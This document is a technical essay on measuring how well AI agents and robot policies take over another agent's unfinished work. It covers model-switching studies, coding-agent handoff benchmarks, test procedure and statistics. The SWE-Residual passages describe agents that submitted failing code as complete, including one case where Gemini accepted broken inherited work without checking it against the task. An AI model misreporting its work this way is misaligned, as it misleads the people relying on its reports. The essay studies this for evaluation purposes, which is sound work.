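*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) comes closer to a takeover between equals. Qwen3.6-27B started work on 75 SWE-bench tasks and was interrupted at up to three points in each, after its first edit to the program, its first test result, and its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 half-finished tasks. Three models of similar size then continued each one: Qwen3.6-27B itself, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2 24B. Qwen's results when continuing its own work provide a rough equivalent of the own-state failure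 rate.

At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the program already passed the official tests, so the next model only had to avoid breaking it. At another 110, the work was unfinished. At the other ten, Qwen had broken something that used to work, but these are too few to compare. The table gives the solve rates in percent.

| Model that continues | Unfinished, files only | Unfinished, full record | Already solved, files only | Already solved, full record |
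|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (same model) | 23.6 | 27.3 | 88.5 | 93.4 |
| Gemma | 17.3 | 23.6 | 95.1 | 96.7 |
| Devstral | 13.6 | 24.5 | 77.0 | 95.1 |

Gemma and Devstral benefited more than Qwen did from the full record of Qwen's work. On unfinished tasks, the record raised the solve rate by 3.6 points for Qwen, 6.4 for Gemma and 10.9 for Devstral. If models had trouble with another model's text, Gemma and Devstral should have gained less than Qwen. With the record, all three models also kept working solutions intact about equally often. Qwen failed to do so four times, Gemma twice and Devstral three times.

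The already solved tasks are the clearest controllable states in these coding experiments, because the model could succeed by changing nothing. Devstral ruined 14 of the 61 solutions when it had only the files, and three when it also had the record. It probably could not identify the work as complete from the files alone.

Opus and Sol, by contrast, did better without the previous model's text. The results probably differ because Opus and Sol inherited text from clearly weaker models, while Gemma and Devstral inherited it from a model of about their own size. KC and Budathoki's instruction to treat the record as another agent's notes and check it before relying on it may also have helped, though simply telling Opus about the switch had helped it only a little.

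The experiment's evidence is limited because most groups differ by only a few tasks, and the significance tests ignore that up to three interruptions come from the same original task. KC and Budathoki also don't compare the takeovers with uninterrupted runs by the same models, so Devstral's lower solve rate on unfinished work could simply mean that it is worse at programming than Qwen. In a larger study, they interrupt each of the three models and confirm that the record saves effort, but they don't report solve rates.

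### Switching models in a conversation

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested all combinations of nine commercial and open-weight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model wrote every reply except the last, and another wrote the last. If $s_{A \to B}(e)$ is the score on conversation $e$ when model $A$ begins and model $B$ finishes, the effect of the switch is

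$$\Delta_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}_e\big[s_{A \to B}(e) - s_{B \to B}(e)\big].$$

The second term is the score when $B$ writes the whole conversation, so the formula compares $B$ continuing another model's replies with $B$ continuing its own.

The experiments used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In Multi-IF, a user adds new instructions in each of three turns, and the final reply passes only if the conversation satisfies them all. In CoQA, the models answer ten questions about a passage that stays in view, and the score measures how closely the last answer matches the reference wording.

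Of the 72 combinations of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant effect on Multi-IF and 16 on CoQA. Chance alone would produce about four on each. Many of the effects were improvements. GPT-5-nano, the weakest of the nine models on Multi-IF, solved 13.1 percentage points more tasks when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies. The largest loss was 7.6 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 continued from GPT-5-nano. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the last model tends to keep to the format and habits of the earlier replies, good or bad.

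The sum of two numbers explains about 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. The first measures how much the earlier model's replies help or harm the next model, and the second measures how much the later model gains or loses when it follows another. A model whose replies help on one benchmark tends to help on the other, with a correlation of about 0.6. How well a model copes with another's replies is much less consistent between the benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.2, so a model that handles takeovers well in one task may handle them badly in another.

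Models that score well when they write the whole conversation also tend to score well when they take over from another model. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation between a model's score on its own conversations and its average score after the eight other models' replies is about 0.8 on Multi-IF and 0.9 on CoQA. These figures are rough because they cover only nine models, and a switch at the last reply leaves little time for errors to build up. But in these conversations, choosing the model with the best ordinary score would usually have given one of the best models for takeovers too.

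## How should an evaluation suite measure return and takeover failure separately?

In the conversation experiments, models with good ordinary scores also did well after a switch, but humanoids with high returns often fell after a takeover. Testers can't know in advance which pattern a new agent will follow, so they have to measure ordinary performance and takeover failure separately. The relay evaluation shows how to do this for simulated robots. Other tasks need further controls, and all such tests need more careful treatment of sample size.

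### The procedure

A takeover test has six steps:

1. Before any test begins, decide what counts as a failure and how long the test agent must keep going.
2. Train or collect strangers that differ in algorithm, random seed and skill.
3. Keep some of these strangers out of all training and tuning.
4. Draw states from the strangers' runs, and confirm that each state is controllable.
5. Restore the full state of the simulator, or all the files, and compare the copy with the original.
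6. Let the test agent continue from each state, more than once if chance affects the outcome.

Testers need to define failure before they run the evaluation, because otherwise they could pick the definition that gives the result they want. The SAC humanoids' failure rate varied between 21% and 38% depending on the horizon alone. Testers can record when each failure happens and publish the rate at several horizons, as long as they name the main one beforehand. They also need a rule for time limits. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated robot arms, gives every policy the task's full step allowance after the handover, so a slow predecessor can't use up the test agent's time.

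Strangers should differ in skill because a suite that used only slow runners could make some humanoids look much safer than they are. Training the strangers takes most of the computation. Training nine strangers takes 27 million simulator steps, while testing one SAC humanoid on 500 states from each takes at most 2.25 million. Research groups can publish their trained strangers so that others don't have to repeat the training, though developers can then train against them.

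Keeping whole agents out of training is stricter than keeping out individual states. RoboRecover has 1,000 handover states in each of two simulated settings, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and reserves 200 in each for testing. In RoboTwin, the same four policies produced both the training states and the test states. A policy trained on this set has already practised on states from all four, so a good test score wouldn't show that it can take over from a fifth. *EgoRecovery* (2026), which trains robots on people's demonstrations of how to recover from failures, has a similar limit, because its tests begin from new failed positions of the same kinds as in training. Tuning needs a separate set of agents too, since a developer who picks settings by their results on the test agents has in effect trained on them.

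Lan and colleagues relied on the stranger's original run to confirm that a state is controllable. Running the stranger several more times from the saved state is a better check, because it shows whether the first success was lucky. Li, Zhao and colleagues had four policies attempt the task five times each from every candidate state, and kept the state if 2 to 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. The lower limit removes states that may be hopeless. Removing easy states with the upper limit makes the benchmark harder but distorts the failure rate. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time from easy states, which make up 80% of handovers, and 50% of the time from the rest. Its true failure rate is 11.6%, but a test without the easy states would measure 50%.

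Errors in restoring a state can look like failures by the test agent. RoboRecover replays the recorded actions from the start of the task and keeps a state only if the gripper and objects end up within 2 mm of their original positions and the camera images match closely. About 97% of candidates passed these checks. For coding agents, *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restores a code repository by applying the earlier agent's changes to the original files. When the task involves a whole computer, it replays the earlier agent's commands and saves the result, including any programs still running. It then reruns the task's tests to confirm that the restored work still fails.

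The suite also needs a rule for what the test agent has in memory when it takes over. Many policies use the last few camera images, which at that point come from the other agent's run. RoboRecover resets each policy's memory at the handover. This treats all policies alike, but a policy that depends on earlier images may do worse simply because it has none.

### Controls

A failure after a takeover can have causes unrelated to the other agent. Each control in the table tests for one of them.

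| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The stranger continues from the same restored state | The state was hopeless, or the copy was faulty |
| The test agent restarts from the middle of its own runs | Restarting midway is enough to cause failure |
| A language model starts the whole task afresh | The task is too hard for this model |
| A language model receives the files without the earlier text | The earlier text causes the failure |

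Restarts from the test agent's own runs would expose the problem with missing camera images, since the agent loses its memory in those restarts too. If removing the earlier text leaves failures just as common, the text wasn't the cause, but if it makes them rarer, as it did when stronger models took over from weaker ones, the text was at least part of the cause.

When testers compare the cost of a fresh start with that of a takeover, they should include the cost of the abandoned work, as Ganz and colleagues did.

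One successful attempt from the original files doesn't prove that a model can reliably do the task. SWE-Residual compares how agents do from the original files and from another agent's failed work. Three of the agents failed between 62% and 81% of the time when they inherited failed work on tasks they had solved from the original files. Some of these failures would probably have happened on a second fresh attempt, because an agent that solves a task half the time will often succeed once and then fail. Li and Goyal largely avoided this problem by using questions that a model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. An evaluation suite could also include a second fresh attempt at every task and use its failure rate to estimate how much of the drop is due to chance.

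### What to report

Testers should publish the average return, the own-state failure rate and a table of takeover failures with one row for each test agent and one column for each stranger. A single average over that table can hide large differences. In RoboTwin, the policy X-VLA completed the task from 67.3% of the states left by the policy π0.5 but from only 43.2% of those left by SmolVLA. Another policy, Fast-WAM, completed it from 32.1% and 61.5% respectively. X-VLA has the better average unless SmolVLA supplies more than about two-thirds of the states, so the ranking can depend on the mix of states.

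The same thing happened with RoboRecover's overall scores. A policy called LingBot-VA came first, with 59.5%, when every state counted equally, but Fast-WAM came first when each of nine kinds of problem, such as holding an object at the wrong angle, counted equally.

The worst cells of the table deserve special attention because a user may have one of those pairings of agents. But chance tends to inflate the highest of many measured failure rates. Suppose an agent fails from 6% of every stranger's states, and a tester tries 50 independent states from each of ten strangers. The worst cell will more likely than not show a failure rate of 12% or more. Testers should therefore retest the worst cells on new states and publish both results.

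### An example with two agents

Suppose agents A and B have the same average return. Agent A fails in 0.5% of its own runs and after 38% of takeovers. Agent B fails in 0.6% of its own runs and after 6% of takeovers. If takeovers make up a share $w$ of all runs, an agent's total failure rate is

$$F_{\text{total}} = (1-w)\,F_{\text{ordinary}} + w\,F_{\text{takeover}}.$$

When 5% of runs are takeovers, agent A fails about 2.4% of the time and agent B about 0.9%. To find where they are equally safe, set the two totals equal:

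$$0.5 + 37.5\,w = 0.6 + 5.4\,w, \qquad w = \frac{0.1}{32.1} \approx 0.3\%.$$

Agent B is safer than agent A when more than about one run in 320 is a takeover. A suite that published only a combined score, calculated for 5% takeovers, would rank B first for every user. But a user with 0.1% takeovers would do slightly better with A, which would fail on 0.54% of runs, compared with 0.61% for B. If the suite publishes the separate rates, each user can calculate the combined score for their own value of $w$.

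The difference between the agents' takeover failure rates is also much easier to measure than the difference between their ordinary failure rates. A tester needs roughly 25 independent takeovers per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 38% and B's 6% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the gap between 0.5% and 0.6% with the same probability takes about 86,000 ordinary runs per agent, so the tester might never find out which agent is safer in ordinary runs.

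### How many states, runs and agents

An agent that never fails in a test can still have a failure rate above zero. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the states are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ states is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% confidence upper limit on $p$ of about $3/n$. For 500 states without a failure, the limit is about 0.6%.

States from the same run aren't independent, because the stranger has the same gait throughout. With $m$ states per run and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes in the same run, the effective number of states is

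$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The relay evaluation takes five states from each run. If $\rho$ is 0.5, 500 states carry as much information as 167 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.8%. A tester can't estimate $\rho$ from a test without failures, so a cautious tester would count each run only once, which leaves 100 runs and a limit of 3%. Taking one state from each of 500 runs avoids the problem, and extra runs by a trained stranger take little extra work.

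Each of these limits applies to one test agent and one stranger. Suppose an agent takes over safely from nine strangers, with enough trials to leave no doubt about each result. If the nine are a random sample of possible strangers, up to 28% of possible strangers could still make the agent fail, and testing more states per stranger would not lower that figure.

The number of strangers limits precision in the same way when failures are common. If an agent's failure rate varies between strangers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average over nine strangers has a standard error of 10 points, no matter how many states each stranger supplies. Halving that error to 5 points takes 36 strangers.

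Testers can include this uncertainty by resampling, or bootstrapping. They draw a new group of strangers at random from the original group, allowing repeats. They draw runs from each stranger in the same way, keeping the states from one run together, and recalculate the failure rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate confidence interval. Testers keep the test agent fixed when evaluating one finished agent, but they also have to resample the test agents when evaluating a training method, because another random seed might have produced a safer or more fragile agent.

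Li, Zhao and colleagues apply part of this method. They resample whole runs 10,000 times, drawing from the 183 runs that supplied the 200 RoboTwin test states. They don't resample the four policies that produced the states, so their intervals don't show how much the scores would change with other predecessors. More generally, resampling gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few agents. If the test contains no failures, every resampled set also contains none, so the interval has no width and testers should use the $3/n$ limit instead.

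### Searching for rare failures

Random sampling is good enough when an agent fails after 38% of takeovers, but once better training makes failures rare, a tester may run thousands of trials without seeing one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained humanoids to stand without falling, and a typical one fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the training took.

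Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from each starting position. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the network on falls by earlier, less capable versions of the same agent. To find a failure, the tester draws many random starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent falls.

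The search found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. For a simulated car, where failure meant hitting a wall, the search took a median of 5 episodes instead of 1,000, and the median speed-up was 198-fold.

Like the KataGo adversaries' win rates, these results don't show how common failures are in ordinary use. To estimate a rate, each result needs a weight. For takeovers, let $v(s)$ be how often a state comes up in ordinary stranger runs and $q(s)$ how often the tester picks it. With $c_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate is

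$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{v(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,c_i.$$

Suppose 1% of states are risky, the agent fails from half of those, and it never fails from the others. The true failure rate is 0.5%. A tester who picks risky states half the time sees failures in 25% of trials. Weighting each failure by $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ recovers the true rate, since $25\% \times 0.02 = 0.5\%$.

The weights work only if the tester has some chance of picking every state from which the agent could fail. Always picking the riskiest state breaks this rule. Uesato and colleagues therefore estimate the failure rate by drawing random positions and accepting each with a probability that rises with its predicted risk. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. For the car, it needed 750 instead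 of 11,000.

The method can also help a developer choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the versions had never failed, so the tester could only guess which of those was safest. With the risk predictor, the tester chose a version that failed less than a third as often as the one they chose with random testing.

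The main danger is that the agent fails in a way that earlier versions never did. The predictor would rate the states that lead to this failure as safe, so few trials would start from them and the failure estimate would usually be too low. Running random tests alongside the search guards against this and at most doubles the amount of testing. For takeovers, testers could apply the same method to states reached by other agents instead of starting positions. The agent's own value estimates might serve as a first predictor on Humanoid, but probably not on Hopper.

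RoboRecover's scores don't include such weights. In its LIBERO half, 127 of the 200 test states come from runs in which the researchers added random errors to the robot's early movements. People created another 31 by deliberately steering the robot into trouble. These states are useful for comparing policies, but the scores don't measure how often a policy would fail in use.

### Takeover tests in current benchmarks

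Robot benchmarks mostly start each test from a prepared scene. According to *LIBERO-Recover* (2026), they vary conditions their designers defined in advance, such as an object's position or appearance. LIBERO-Recover and RoboRecover instead start from situations that arose while a robot was acting.

In RoboRecover, all six policies tested on LIBERO did worse from handover states than from the usual start. UnifoLM had the highest success rate from the usual start, 98.8%, but succeeded from only 48.0% of the handover states. π0.5 had a lower success rate from the usual start, 94.2%, but the highest from handover states, 64.4%.

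Several benchmarks now test takeovers by language models. SWE-Residual has the clearest comparison with ordinary performance. In each of its 198 cases, an earlier agent submitted its work as complete although hidden tests still failed. The next agent receives the original request and the inherited files, but no sign that anything is wrong. The table gives success rates in percent on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that involve operating a whole computer through typed commands.

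| Agent | DeepSWE, fresh start | DeepSWE, inherited work | Terminal-Bench, fresh start | Terminal-Bench, inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 14.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9 | 15.4 | 38.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6 | 33.5 | 71.4 | 36.5 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8 | 13.0 | 42.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1 | 30.6 | 33.3 | 12.7 |

Every agent did much worse with inherited work, even though half of the inherited DeepSWE solutions already passed at least 98.4% of the tests. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.1 on DeepSWE, so it is more accurate to call the rankings unrelated than reversed, as Li, Liu and colleagues do. On Terminal-Bench, the correlation is about 0.8. With only five agents, neither correlation is reliable, but the large drop is clear in both sets.

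The agents could have avoided the DeepSWE losses by discarding the inherited changes and starting again from the original code, but none did. In 59% to 88% of failed attempts, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. In one case, Gemini reviewed the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. When it had started from the original code, it had passed all 11 of the hidden tests that this submission failed.

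SWE-Residual doesn't show whether the agents accepted this work because another agent had produced it. None of the five continued its own failed submissions, so there was no equivalent of the own-state control. An agent might accept its own unfinished work just as readily if it looked complete.

*Recovery-Bench* starts agents from failed attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks and gives them the record of what the earlier agent did. GPT-5 did relatively poorly from a fresh start but much better in these recovery tests. Letta (2025), the company behind the benchmark, attributes the difficulty to files the earlier agent damaged and to errors in the record. The next agent also learns from the record that something has gone wrong, whereas in SWE-Residual it has to discover this itself.

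*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) gives all receiving models the same history and handover point, so differences in what they inherited can't explain differences in their scores. In 300 of its tasks, GPT-5 works on a software problem for ten steps, and the next model has to name the relevant files and lines. These tasks measure whether a model can find the right code from another model's notes, but not whether it can finish the repair. Because GPT-5 produced all 300 histories, the results fill only one column of the table of agents and strangers.

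The benchmarks differ in where their states come from and in whether they measure ordinary performance on the same tasks.

| Test | Runs that supply the states | What the next agent receives | Ordinary performance measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Successful | State only | Yes |
| RoboRecover | Mostly failed | State only | Yes |
| SWE-Residual | Failed, but submitted as complete | Files or whole computer | Yes |
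| Recovery-Bench | Failed | Computer and record | Yes |
| Ganz and colleagues | Interrupted | Files, with or without text | Yes |
| KC and Budathoki | Interrupted | Files, with or without record | No |

None of the newer tests in the table takes its states only from runs that went on to succeed. They therefore measure how well an agent copes with bad or unfinished work, which is useful but mixes two problems. A suite could separate them by running every test agent on states from successful runs and, separately, on states from failed ones. KC and Budathoki already have most of what this requires, because their 2,172 takeover runs start every model from the same saved repositories.

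### Two objections

The strangers should be chosen to match real use, since a developer may object that the test states will never occur there. If a robot always takes over from the same walking controller, that controller is the right stranger, and the other columns of the table matter only if someone replaces or updates it. A car that takes over from people needs states from human driving, because agents trained by reinforcement learning may drive quite differently. Once a system is in use, its developer can draw test states from recorded takeovers. Even rare takeovers can matter. In the example with two agents, one takeover in 320 runs was enough to change which agent was safer.

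Another objection is that developers will train their agents to pass the suite. This does no harm if the agents learn to take over from unfamiliar agents. But they could overfit to a public set of test states, much as the humanoids that trained with a single pretrained agent failed more often with others.

To find out which has happened, testers can train new strangers after the developer has finished the agent, then compare the agent's failure rates on the old and new states. Li, Liu and colleagues provide a pipeline that produces new inherited work from other agents, which would make this practical for coding. The new states might be harder, so testers also need to run an agent that has never trained on the suite. If that agent fails equally often on both sets, while the developer's agent fails from 3% of the old states and 20% of the new ones, testers should publish the 20% rate.
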